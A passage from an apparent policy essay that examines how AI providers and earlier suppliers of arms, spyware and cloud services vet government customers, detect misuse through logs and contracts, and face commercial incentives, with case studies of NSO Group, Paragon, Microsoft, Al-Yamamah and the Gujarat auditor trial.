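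A provider that installs a model on a government's closed network could adopt an improved version of the Swiss rule. The contract could let the provider's security-cleared staff visit and read a sample of the logs. If the government refused to show the logs, the provider would not supply the next model.

### What hosted access makes possible

A provider that hosts its model can directly observe how customers use it. It can keep each request and answer, use software to flag suspicious ones, and have staff review them. This is why Anthropic normally requires data retention in its Cyber Verification Program. If staff find misuse, they can narrow the customer's access or close the account the same day, whereas the Pentagon couldn't take back any Jeeps in Guatemala.

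Limits on resale make the logs more useful, because the provider knows whose conduct they record. When a security firm in Anthropic's programme works for its own clients, a named company officer must sign off on the service, and the clients receive only finished work, such as a report or a patch.

Logs still leave out a lot. If the hypothetical police agency asked a model to summarise messages from "suspect 14", the provider might not realise that the suspect was a journalist. It wouldn't know whether a judge had approved the search, or whether officers later arrested the journalist's sources. An agency could also divide a forbidden task into requests that look harmless, or spread the requests across several accounts. The provider has much better evidence than an arms exporter, but it sometimes has to ask the customer to explain it.

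Closing an account also cannot undo earlier use, because the customer keeps every answer it has received, including any list of dissidents or working attack code. A provider that finds misuse after six months can prevent only further misuse, so quick detection matters more than the ability to close an account instantly.

### When the advantage disappears

A provider loses much of this advantage if it agrees to zero data retention. It may still be able to block a request as it arrives, but it cannot go back through old requests when a newspaper reports an abuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require this term. Providers may therefore be less able to monitor governments than customers with less power over other people.

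Governments have legitimate reasons to keep secrets from an AI provider. Forethought suggests that the law could require the US government to log its use of AI, with software reporting suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. The provider would then not see secret files, but an independent body could still examine them. This works only where the overseers have real power. In a country where no court or parliament can question the security service, the people the provider was worried about would control the logs.

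A provider whose model runs on a customer's closed network is in roughly the position of an arms exporter without an inspection agreement.

If the customer has the weights, the provider can't be sure its safeguards still exist. Ansari found that fine-tuning (training a finished model further) removes the safeguards inside the model. Safeguards on the platform that runs the model can survive, but a customer running the model on its own computers controls the platform too. Even for hosted models, Ansari considers the available mechanisms ready only against users of low or medium capability.

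### Subsidiaries and fraudulent accounts

Good logs are of limited use if a provider doesn't know who the customer is. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (July 2026) discussed a Financial Times report that Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were customers of OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to China's military. The list restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, but export law did not stop AI companies from serving the subsidiaries.

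Google said it allows services in Singapore and Hong Kong but bans distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. OpenAI said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude a Chinese-controlled subsidiary wherever it was based.

A subsidiary that discloses its owner hasn't deceived anyone, and its access becomes diversion only when it lets unapproved people use the model. This is hard to detect from outside the company, because the parent company's staff could use the subsidiary's account or ask for its results. In June 2026 OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. OpenAI apparently found something through monitoring that it had missed during approval, though people outside OpenAI can't tell how much the users had already extracted.

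Anthropic has accused Alibaba of much more deliberate evasion. In a letter to the US Senate's banking committee, it alleged that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude through nearly 29 million exchanges. The Atlantic Council's article includes no reply from Alibaba. Anthropic has the logs, so it is well placed to know, but it also competes with Alibaba and favours tighter controls on Chinese companies. Outsiders would need to see some of the evidence to judge the accusation.

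If the numbers are right, the accounts averaged about 1,160 exchanges each. A busy programmer could make that many, so a provider looking at one account at a time might find nothing unusual. It would have to notice that thousands of accounts shared payment details, network addresses or patterns of questions. Closing the accounts would not recover the answers or remove what a model had already learned from them.

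### How easy is it to hide behind a company?

A dishonest customer can buy a real company whose records don't name the owner instead of forging a company's papers. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how hard this is by posing as customers and sending more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that set up companies, in 182 countries. International standards require such firms to identify their customers.

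Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made little difference. Offering firms extra money for secrecy made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

Some countries have changed their rules since then, and the researchers stopped before buying any companies, so a few firms might have asked for documents later. Still, the experiment suggests that a registration number is weak evidence of who controls a company. A provider that checks the number in a public registry may be relying on an intermediary that never asked for documents.

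The researchers also randomly varied what the pretend customers said about themselves, which let them measure how firms responded to different risks. A provider could test its own vetting the same way, by having outsiders apply through shell companies and counting how many it approves. The provider would know how many bad applicants there were, so it could calculate the share it approved, which Blue Lantern's 27% does not measure.

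## What happened when spyware and cloud companies vetted their own government customers?

Arms exporters are states, so their record is a poor guide to how a company vets a government that is also its customer. Two Israeli spyware makers, NSO Group and Paragon, and Microsoft's cloud business are closer precedents. NSO's published vetting is more thorough than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. But in the best-known cases involving NSO, Paragon and Microsoft, outsiders found the alleged misuse before the supplier did.

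### How NSO Group vets a government

Spyware secretly collects data from someone's phone or computer. NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware for phones, and licenses it only to government agencies. The company's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2023) reports 56 customers in 31 countries. It also describes NSO's human rights due diligence, a continuing process for finding, preventing and answering for harm to people when that harm is linked to its products.

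NSO's compliance staff first give the customer's country a score from 1 to 100, using nine outside indices on subjects such as press freedom, corruption and political stability. The Cato Institute's arms sales index uses three of the same indices. The staff then put the proposed deal in one of four categories, based on factors such as the product, the type of agency and the length of the licence. In 2021, NSO raised its minimum country score from 20 to 25. It also keeps a separate list of 58 countries to which it won't sell. A country that scores between 26 and 45 can still buy, but NSO treats the deal as a moderate or elevated risk.

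Next, staff review the country's surveillance law, the agency's internal safeguards and news reports in the local language. Riskier deals may also need an outside investigator or a local lawyer's opinion. NSO's warning signs include surveillance without independent approval and laws that set no limit on how long surveillance can last. The hypothetical police agency that searches phones without a warrant would pass Leahy vetting, but NSO's procedure ought to flag it before the agency had abused anyone.

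NSO's general counsel decides the final risk rating and sits on the three-person committee that approves sales, along with the chief executive and the head of the client business. A board committee can veto the riskier deals, but its five members also include the chief executive and the general counsel, and NSO described only one of the five as independent. The Israeli defence ministry must then license each export of Pegasus, and NSO says the ministry has refused several.

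Pegasus customers promise in their contracts to use the spyware only against terrorism and serious crime, to get any warrant the law requires, and not to target people for their political opinions or for defending human rights. Where local law falls short of international norms, the contract also requires a surveillance procedure that includes written approval from an independent authority. An AI provider could borrow this idea to partly fill a gap in a country's law without waiting for the law to change, but only if the country has an independent authority to give the approval.

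NSO can also shut down a customer's whole system remotely with a kill switch. Pegasus logs what each operator does, including which phones they target, and customers can't alter the log. But NSO can read it only with the customer's permission, and says it otherwise doesn't know whom its customers are targeting. The contract requires customers to cooperate with investigations, and NSO can suspend a customer that refuses. NSO can therefore cut off a customer about as easily as the provider of a hosted model can, but someone has to tell it about the misuse first.

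### Refused sales and ended contracts

By mid-2021, NSO Group had turned down more than $300 million in sales on human rights grounds, according to its first *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021). The 2023 report adds that NSO had since rejected about 10% of new opportunities, which made up roughly 35% of the value of all the deals staff had proposed. The average rejected deal was therefore nearly five times as large as the average deal that went through, so NSO was refusing some large deals. These are NSO's own figures, though, and Israel might never have licensed some of the rejected deals.

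Between 2021 and the end of 2023, NSO received 39 outside reports of possible misuse and opened 19 investigations. It suspended or cut off six customers, which cost it $57 million in revenue. NSO had 60 customers in 2021, so about one in ten of those it had vetted lost access within three years. In the earlier worked example, only about one approved customer in 200 was a misuser. Spyware buyers are probably riskier than most AI customers, because spyware has no use except spying on people. But six is probably an undercount of the misusers, since NSO mostly investigated what outsiders reported.

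The 2021 report puts allegations of misuse at less than 0.5% of the times customers used Pegasus. This figure is nearly worthless as an estimate of misuse, because most people whose phones Pegasus infects never find out and so can't make an allegation.

### Abuse by approved customers

NSO adopted its due diligence procedure in April 2020. From June 2020 to November 2021, someone used Pegasus at least 226 times against staff of El Faro, an independent Salvadoran news outlet, and the attacks became more frequent just before it published major investigations. These details come from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the journalists, as reported in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026). NSO's procedure requires it to review each customer every year, so if one customer was responsible for all the attacks, at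 least one review should have been due while they were happening. Nobody outside NSO can check whether that review took place, because NSO doesn't name its customers. The journalists sued partly to identify the customer.

Serbia is a more recent example. In February 2025 Amnesty International found that someone had used Pegasus against two Serbian journalists, the third time in two years that it had documented such targeting there. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by The Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that examines phones for spyware, found with high confidence that Pegasus had also infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian partner of the group, called the latest surveillance the country's biggest wave of spyware surveillance yet (Starks, 2026, *Pegasus, NoviSpy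 variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*). Either NSO kept supplying a customer after Amnesty had published evidence against that customer three times, or a different customer also targeted Serbian critics.

Victims have had little success in court. People whom NSO's customers targeted outside the United States have sued in American courts, which *Litigating Commercial Spyware* (2026) attributes to a wider failure of regulation. On 30 September 2026, a California judge dismissed the El Faro journalists' case against NSO for lack of jurisdiction. The plaintiffs' lawyers say they will appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* (2026).

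WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, did better because the attacks had gone through its own servers. It sued NSO over the targeting of about 1,400 users in 2019. The court found that it had jurisdiction because NSO had "caused a digital transmission to enter California", as Just Security reported. A jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge found this excessive and cut it to about $4 million, but also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The reduced sum is much less than the revenue NSO says it lost by cutting off six customers. The case concerned NSO's abuse of WhatsApp's systems, so NSO could have lost even if it had chosen every customer carefully.

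In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of violating the court order. Its evidence came from one security engineer, who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO. WhatsApp withheld the details of his method because spyware makers could use them to avoid detection. On 16 October the judge ruled that the evidence wasn't clear and convincing, and said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" (Smalley 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). An AI provider that had to prove a customer's misuse in court would face the same choice between exposing its detection methods and losing the case.

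It is also unclear how much NSO can see of the data its customers collect. On 3 December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that the company had access to data its spyware had collected, while Polish prosecutors charged nine people in a surveillance investigation. Starks (2026) notes in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that NSO has long denied having such access. If Tusk is right, NSO's main excuse for missing its customers' abuses, that it cannot see their data, is false.

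### NSO's newest report

NSO published another transparency report on 7 January 2026. According to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*, the report leaves out how many customers the company has, how many it refused and how many it cut off. Those figures were the most useful part of the earlier reports, so their omission made the company harder to assess just as new infections were appearing in Serbia.

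John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab said NSO had no problem selling to autocrats, whatever its policy. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights group, disputed NSO's description of Israeli licensing as stringent, because Israel had approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda. NSO had also cited its submission to the Pall Mall Process, a British and French effort to limit abuse of commercial hacking tools, as a sign of responsible governance. French and British officials replied that they hadn't invited the company and that sending a submission doesn't make anyone a responsible actor.

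NSO had a political reason to look responsible. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that the company was spending heavily on US lobbying and had announced in November 2025 that David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and a friend of President Trump, would become its chairman. An AI company's transparency report could likewise become advertising unless the company commits in advance to publishing the same figures every year.

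### Paragon and Italy

Paragon Solutions said it sold its spyware, Graphite, only to democracies, a much simpler rule than NSO's. Italy clearly qualified, with free elections, independent courts and a parliamentary committee, COPASIR, that oversees the intelligence agencies.

Early in 2025, reports named two Italians among Graphite's targets: Luca Casarini, founder of the migrant sea-rescue group Mediterranea Saving Humans, and Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage. On 5 February the government confirmed that seven WhatsApp users in Italy had been targeted, but denied involvement. A week later a minister, Luca Ciriani, told parliament that the intelligence services used such tools in strict compliance with the constitution (ANSA, 2025). He also denied that Paragon had ended its relationship with Italy. The government said it would discuss all other details, which were classified,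 only with COPASIR.

International IDEA (2025), which monitors democracy worldwide, says Italian media reported in March that the official in charge of the intelligence agencies had admitted that the government approved surveillance of some activists. He reportedly called it part of a "preventive investigation into illegal immigration" and said the government had classified the rescue group as a national security threat.

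In June COPASIR concluded that the agencies had used the spyware lawfully and stated unequivocally that they had not targeted Cancellato, according to Decode39, an Italian foreign affairs site. Paragon then told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had offered the government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and that it had cancelled the contracts because Italy declined, according to LaPresse (2025). COPASIR said the agencies had suspended the contract and then ended it themselves. Osservatorio Nessuno (2025), an Italian digital rights group, pointed out that the government had changed its story repeatedly. It first played down the victims, then said the contracts were still in effect, then said it had suspended them.

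If Paragon's account is right, the company handled the dispute well. Like Switzerland after its inspection in Lebanon, it could stop supplying the customer without proving what had happened. But the check it proposed involved system logs on the platforms the Italian agencies were using, so Paragon couldn't carry it out alone. Italy may have had a legitimate reason to refuse, since few intelligence services would want a foreign company looking through their records. If Italy didn't target Cancellato, it is still not known who did.

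### Does it help to sell only to democracies?

The surveillance of the activists is a more awkward case for Paragon's rule than the dispute over Cancellato, because an elected government reportedly approved the surveillance and the oversight committee found it lawful. Screening customers by regime type and limiting them to lawful uses would not have prevented spying on a sea-rescue charity, so a vendor that wanted to prevent it would have needed to prohibit it specifically.

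Italy's institutions helped after the fact. Parliament's committee investigated and questioned Paragon, and journalists reported what officials had said. In an autocracy the story might never have come out, so abuses by democracies are probably overrepresented among the known cases. The Italian case therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that full democracies treat people better on average, although that evidence doesn't measure surveillance.

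Other European cases also cast doubt on how quickly democracies correct themselves. Paganini (2026) writes in *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* that people targeted with the three spyware tools in Europe have faced years of legal battles and got few answers, because governments invoke national security. In a briefing for investors, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) calls assurances such as selling only to democracies "reputational cover, not risk controls". This goes a little too far, because refusing autocracies presumably keeps spyware away from some of the worst users. It's a reasonable first filter, but Paragon's experience suggests that suppliers still need to assess the surveillance law of customers who pass and secure a right to inspect them.

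### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sells the Israeli defence ministry software, cloud computing and AI services such as translation. The company described this as a standard commercial relationship, under the same terms of service that apply to its other customers. Those terms ban mass surveillance of civilians.

After employees and the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft reviewed its relationship with Israel's Ministry of Defense and hired an outside firm to help. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government cloud systems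 that other companies supplied.

On 6 August, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store millions of intercepted phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

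The calls were reportedly stored in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands, so they weren't in either of the blind spots Microsoft described in May. The unit kept them in a closed-off part of Azure, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. A cloud company has good reasons not to read what its customers store, and most customers would leave if it did. But without reading the data, Microsoft could learn little about how the system was used, even though it hosted it. An AI provider that grants zero data retention is in a similar position.

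Microsoft's cut-off also came too late to secure the data. According to the Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. The surveillance may therefore have continued without Microsoft.

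Still, Microsoft acted within 50 days of the article, against an important customer, and without waiting for a court. It cut off services to one unit while continuing to supply the rest of the ministry. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft still supplied products for security and military purposes. The decision shows that a cloud company can withhold support from a single unit, which the Pentagon said was very hard to do in Afghanistan.

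### Vendors that move

Export licensing is supposed to back up a vendor's own vetting. Israel's defence ministry, for example, licenses NSO's exports. A vendor can weaken this check by moving to a country with looser controls. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which members restrict exports of arms and sensitive technology, but some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely.

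*Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) maps 49 spyware vendors, 36 subsidiaries, 95 investors and many other people and firms, using data from 1992 to 2023. It found that vendors regularly changed their names and set up in new jurisdictions, while the same founders kept starting new companies. For example, according to the Atlantic Council, which published the study, the Israeli vendor QuaDream reached the European market through a subsidiary outside Israel after export controls restricted it. The dataset is incomplete because these companies are secretive, and a foreign subsidiary can have ordinary business purposes, but the pattern makes it risky to rely on one country's licensing.

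Sanctions can curb spyware for a while. Activity linked to Predator, spyware made by the Intellexa group, fell after governments imposed sanctions, but researchers later found signs of a revival, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Spyware Vendors' Nebulous Ecosystem Helps Them Evade Sanctions*. The Atlantic Council recommended that governments make it harder for vendors to leave a jurisdiction and automatically review any vendor whose ownership changes.

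A frontier AI company would find it harder to relocate than a spyware firm would, because it depends on enormous data centres and thousands of staff. Its customers can switch providers much more easily. If Unit 8200 did plan to switch to Amazon, it needed only a new contract.

### Who found the misuse?

| Case | Who exposed it | Time until access ended | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus in Serbia | Amnesty International, then the Citizen Lab | No cut-off announced; a new infection in 2026 followed Amnesty's finding of February 2025 | Which customer was responsible |
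| Graphite in Italy | Meta | About four months at most, from the government's confirmation to news of the contract's end | Who targeted Cancellato |
| Azure and Unit 8200 | Journalists | 50 days from publication | Whether the surveillance continued elsewhere |

In both cases where access is known to have ended, the companies acted in response to exposure rather than their own vetting. These cases aren't a fair sample, because a company that catches its own customer misusing a product has little reason to announce it. NSO's figures are better evidence because they cover all its investigations. The company says that the vast majority of recent allegations came from outside. It also says that its continuing checks led it to drop some customers who already had export licences, but doesn't say how many.

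Vetting may have prevented worse abuses, but nobody can count them. NSO's list of 58 excluded countries probably kept Pegasus from some brutal security services. The cases are stronger evidence about what happens after approval, when none of the three companies could see enough on its own to know what its customer was doing.

AI providers can expect less help from outsiders in detecting misuse. Pegasus leaves traces on phones, which the Citizen Lab can examine, and WhatsApp could see attacks passing through its servers. If a police agency seizes a journalist's phone and asks a language model to summarise the messages, the phone will contain no trace of the model. Someone inside the agency could still talk to a reporter, as people familiar with Unit 8200's system apparently did. Otherwise, the only evidence may be in the provider's logs, or in the agency's own logs if the provider has agreed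 not to keep any.

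## Do commercial incentives compromise the assessment?

NSO, Paragon and Microsoft all judged customers who were paying them. Critics of such arrangements make three accusations. Sellers may approve customers they should refuse, because a refusal loses a sale. Assessors may bias their findings to please whoever pays them. And sellers may use safety criteria to favour partners or shut out rivals. The evidence is strongest for biased findings, because researchers have tested for this in a randomised trial. Arms exporters clearly sell to abusive governments despite their own rules, but it is harder to show that money is the reason. The evidence that sellers favour partners or shut out rivals is mostly circumstantial.

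### Do exporters discriminate against abusive governments?

If exporters applied their human rights criteria, abusive governments should be less likely to get weapons from them, or at least get fewer. In *The organized hypocrisy of ethical foreign policy*, Perkins and Neumayer (2010) looked for this pattern in major weapons deliveries from France, Germany, Britain and the United States to developing countries between 1992 and 2004. They first estimated what made a country more likely to receive any weapons in a given year, then what gave a recipient a larger share of the exporter's deliveries. They controlled for factors such as wealth, military capacity, armed conflict, alliances and trade.

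Neither a country's human rights record nor its level of democracy made a statistically significant difference to whether it received weapons from any of the four exporters. Most of the significant results about shares went the wrong way:

| Exporter | Which recipients got a larger or smaller share |
|---|---|
| France | About 90% larger for a country 10 points less democratic, on a 21-point scale |
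| Germany | About 43% smaller for a country 10 points less democratic |
| United Kingdom | About 55% larger for a country 10 points less democratic |
| United States | About 28% larger for each step worse on a five-point scale of abuse |

Only the French result was significant at the usual 5% level, while the others met a looser 10% standard. When the researchers compared the worst abusers with everyone else, those abusers were also more likely to get American weapons in the first place, and Germany's preference for democracies disappeared.

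A lack of statistical significance doesn't prove that officials ignored human rights. The British estimate is so imprecise that each step up the abuse scale could have cut a country's odds of getting weapons by as much as 40% or raised them by as much as 37%. The American estimate is more informative because it makes a cut of more than about 11% per step unlikely.

Self-interest predicted deliveries better. Countries that traded more with France, Britain or the United States were more likely to get weapons from them, and American allies had about 3.4 times the odds of other countries. But an alliance is a strategic reason to sell, and trade often goes with good diplomatic relations, so these results don't show that exporters were motivated by profit.

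Blanton's earlier studies were more favorable to the United States. They found that after the Cold War, abusive governments were less likely to qualify for American weapons, although human rights did not affect how much the qualifying countries got. She counted sales agreements, including those for small arms, and did not control for alliances, trade or military capacity. Perkins and Neumayer think either difference could explain the conflicting findings. If including small arms explains them, the United States may have been stricter about rifles than about fighter jets.

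Germany's record suggests that the wording of a rule matters. *Economic Incentives and the Effectiveness of Nonproliferation Norms* (Schulze, Pamp and Thurner, 2017) analyses German deliveries of major weapons from 1953 to 2013, treating the choice of recipient and the size of the delivery as separate steps. Germany often broke its own standards against supplying countries that were at war or seriously abusing human rights, but after 1990 it complied fully with multilateral arms embargoes. Schulze and colleagues blame the failures on ambiguous rules and secretive decisions. Embargoes are also easier to accept because they bind many competitors at once, so a competitor is less likely to make the sale that a supplier refuses.

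Since 2005 Germany has sold Leopard tanks to several countries outside NATO and the EU after repeatedly refusing them licences. Officials cited security, but the policy loosened when German arms manufacturers were in worse financial shape and needed customers. That timing is closer to evidence of a commercial motive than a correlation with trade is.

### European weapons for Gaddafi

The UN lifted its arms embargo on Libya in 2003, and the EU lifted its own in 2004. Between 2005 and 2010, EU governments approved about €1.13 billion of arms exports to the country. Muammar Gaddafi's government had not become less repressive, and its poor rating on the Political Terror Scale did not change from 2000 to 2010. In 2011 his forces used European weapons to crack down on the uprising against him.

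EU governments had all agreed to the same eight criteria but reached different decisions. In the last three months of 2008, Britain refused to license 130,000 assault rifles for Libya. Germany licensed no small arms for the country, while Belgium, France and Italy supplied them.

The Belgian case comes closest to showing commercial interests overriding an assessment. The regional government of Wallonia licenses arms exports and also owns the gunmaker FN Herstal. In 2008 the company signed a €12 million contract to supply small arms to a Libyan brigade commanded by one of Gaddafi's sons. An advisory commission opposed most of the deal because of Libya's human rights record and the risk of diversion. The company and trade unions pressed for approval, and in June 2009 the regional government issued the licence. A court cancelled it a month later, after the weapons had shipped. Better vetting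 would not have helped, because the commission had already raised the risks and the company's owner had the final say.

European governments also had strategic reasons to be friendly to Gaddafi. He had promised to dismantle his weapons of mass destruction programmes, and they hoped he would continue to moderate. Some of that optimism was probably sincere, but governments competing for Libyan contracts had a reason not to examine it closely.

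### Why adopt rules and then bend them?

The political scientist Jennifer Erickson studied 22 major arms exporters for her book *Dangerous Trade*, using export data from 1981 to 2010 and 67 interviews. Her explanation, discussed in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 14* (Wohlforth, Busby and colleagues, 2017), is that governments commit to ethical rules because they want other governments to see them as responsible. Breaking the rules is hard to detect, and any embarrassment may come after the leaders who signed up have left office, so governments tend to follow their material interests until a scandal threatens them at home.

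One of the reviewers, Joshua Busby, pointed out that Erickson did 18 interviews in Belgium but only 5 in the United States, the largest exporter. He also questioned how she could measure compliance while the standards were still changing. Erickson reports one period of better behaviour, a few years in the early 2000s when leading EU exporters supplied small arms more often to countries with the best human rights records than to those with the worst. The pattern later reversed.

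Anthropic and OpenAI have a similar reason to publish principles, since customers, staff and legislators can read them immediately but can rarely see how the companies apply them. The principles may be sincere, but they are weak evidence of how a company will treat a valuable applicant.

### Al-Yamamah

Starting in 1985, Britain sold Saudi Arabia combat aircraft under a series of contracts known as Al-Yamamah. The main contractor was the company that became BAE Systems. In 2004 the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, began investigating allegations that the company had paid bribes. BAE denied wrongdoing. The Saudis threatened to end cooperation against terrorism and to abandon talks about buying Typhoon fighters. In December 2006 the office's director halted the investigation.

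He said he had acted to protect British lives, not to save the Typhoon order. An international convention against bribery forbids prosecutors from considering national economic interests, so a commercial reason would have been much harder to defend. Saudi Arabia had already signed a contract for 72 Typhoons when the High Court ruled in 2008 that he had unlawfully given in to a threat. The House of Lords reversed that ruling and accepted his judgement about the danger.

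Because the Saudis made both threats together, outsiders can't tell how much the arms order mattered. An AI company could be in the same position with a government that buys its models and also controls its permits or electricity supply. Executives who wanted to keep the contract could sincerely give another reason for tolerating misuse.

### The 2019 emergency sales

On 23 May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency that let the United States go ahead with $8.1 billion in arms deals for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan without the usual congressional review. Members of Congress had placed holds, which are informal objections that the State Department generally respects, on 15 of the 22 deals, mainly because Saudi-led air strikes were killing civilians in Yemen. The blocked deals included at least $3.8 billion in precision-guided weapons and related items.

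The State Department's inspector general concluded that Pompeo had followed the legal procedure (State Department OIG, 2020). The law doesn't define an emergency, and the inspector general did not judge whether one existed. Congress passed three bills to block the deals, but President Trump vetoed them.

The department redacted parts of the public report, but Engel (2020), who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent its members a complete copy. The redacted passages show that staff first proposed declaring an emergency on 3 April, after Pompeo had asked for ways to proceed with the blocked deals. On 4 May he told them to finish the process by 24 May. When the inspector general reviewed the 22 deals late that year, buyers had received everything in only 4, and the department expected deliveries for 5 others to begin in 2020 or later. The inspector general also found that the department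 had not fully assessed the risk that the precision-guided weapons would kill civilians, though the department disagreed that it had to.

Commerce was probably one motive for the emergency declaration, alongside support for the Gulf states against Iran. Increasing arms exports was official policy, and State Department officials told the inspector general that congressional review was getting in the way. Pompeo was looking for a way past the holds seven weeks before he declared the emergency. But the threat from Iran was real. Officials said threats had increased around the time of the declaration, and even slow deliveries may reassure an ally.

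Officials could also legally avoid notifying Congress by keeping transfers small. From January 2017, the department approved 4,221 transfers involving Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, worth an estimated $11.2 billion in total, that each fell below the value at which it had to notify Congress. Some contained components for precision-guided weapons, which Congress was blocking in larger deals. An AI provider that sent only contracts above a certain value to senior reviewers would create the same loophole, because sales staff could divide one contract into several.

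### What happens when the assessor's pay changes?

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. The rules limited how many factories a team could audit and how many years in a row a firm could audit the same factory. Auditors caught filing inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But factories could still buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to measure the pollution.

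Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly chose half of 473 factories for a reform with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
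3. Independent technicians made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the legal limit. The reform cut these false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors. Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest factories improved.

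Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, when 59% actually did.

The trial is strong evidence that the whole package worked, but it can't show how much each part contributed. A company that adopted only the central payment might get much less benefit. Duflo and colleagues also cite research comparing two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors, and their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

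These results apply most directly to documents that applicants buy. Anthropic accepts security certificates and industry accreditations as evidence, and an applicant typically chooses and pays the firm that issues them. A provider could pay a second firm to recheck a random sample of these documents, since an outsider can test whether a company controls its devices and accounts.

They apply less well to a judgement about whether courts restrain a police force, because two honest experts may disagree about a court, whereas a technician can repeat a measurement at the same chimney with the same instrument. The pay of in-house reviewers is also harder to separate from sales. Anthropic and OpenAI pay staff partly in shares, so a reviewer on a fixed salary may still gain when revenue rises.

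Who reads the assessment also matters. In Gujarat the auditors reported to a regulator that wanted accurate readings and penalised the worst polluters. At an AI company, the executives who receive an assessment may want to sign the customer. Honest reviewers wouldn't solve that problem, as the Belgian commission found.

### Do the rules favour partners or exclude rivals?

Safety rules can serve commercial interests without anyone acting in bad faith. European arms manufacturers supported common export rules partly because they wanted competitors in other countries to face the same limits.

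Anthropic's ownership rule keeps its models from Chinese-controlled companies, some of which build competing models. If Alibaba copied Claude's abilities, as Anthropic alleges, excluding it would protect both American security and Anthropic's business. The rule is therefore weak evidence of which motive mattered more. A better test would be whether Anthropic ever refused a major investor, or approved a direct competitor that met its criteria.

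Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, all early members of Project Glasswing, have invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. There is a good security reason to include them, because much of the world runs on their software and chips. But membership also gave them early use of a model that their competitors couldn't buy. Their automatic place in the top tier of Anthropic's cyber programme is a further advantage over equally careful firms that applied later.

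Anthropic's rules for security products also deserve watching, because it has its own code-scanning service. In October 2026 it was not yet accepting applications from firms that wanted to sell rival scanners built on its restricted models. It made no exception for products whose customers could neither direct the model nor see its raw output, although these limits would make the risk similar to that of Anthropic's own service. The delay may be temporary, because Anthropic invited firms to register their interest. If it still refused applications long after it had worked out how to supervise these products, a commercial explanation would become more likely.

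### What AI companies stand to gain

In a leaked July 2025 memo, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf, including the Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, but argued that a company can't easily run on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without the money. He also recognised that potential investors in later funding rounds could gain some influence. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round that September. OpenAI also has Gulf ties, including a planned data centre complex in Abu Dhabi.

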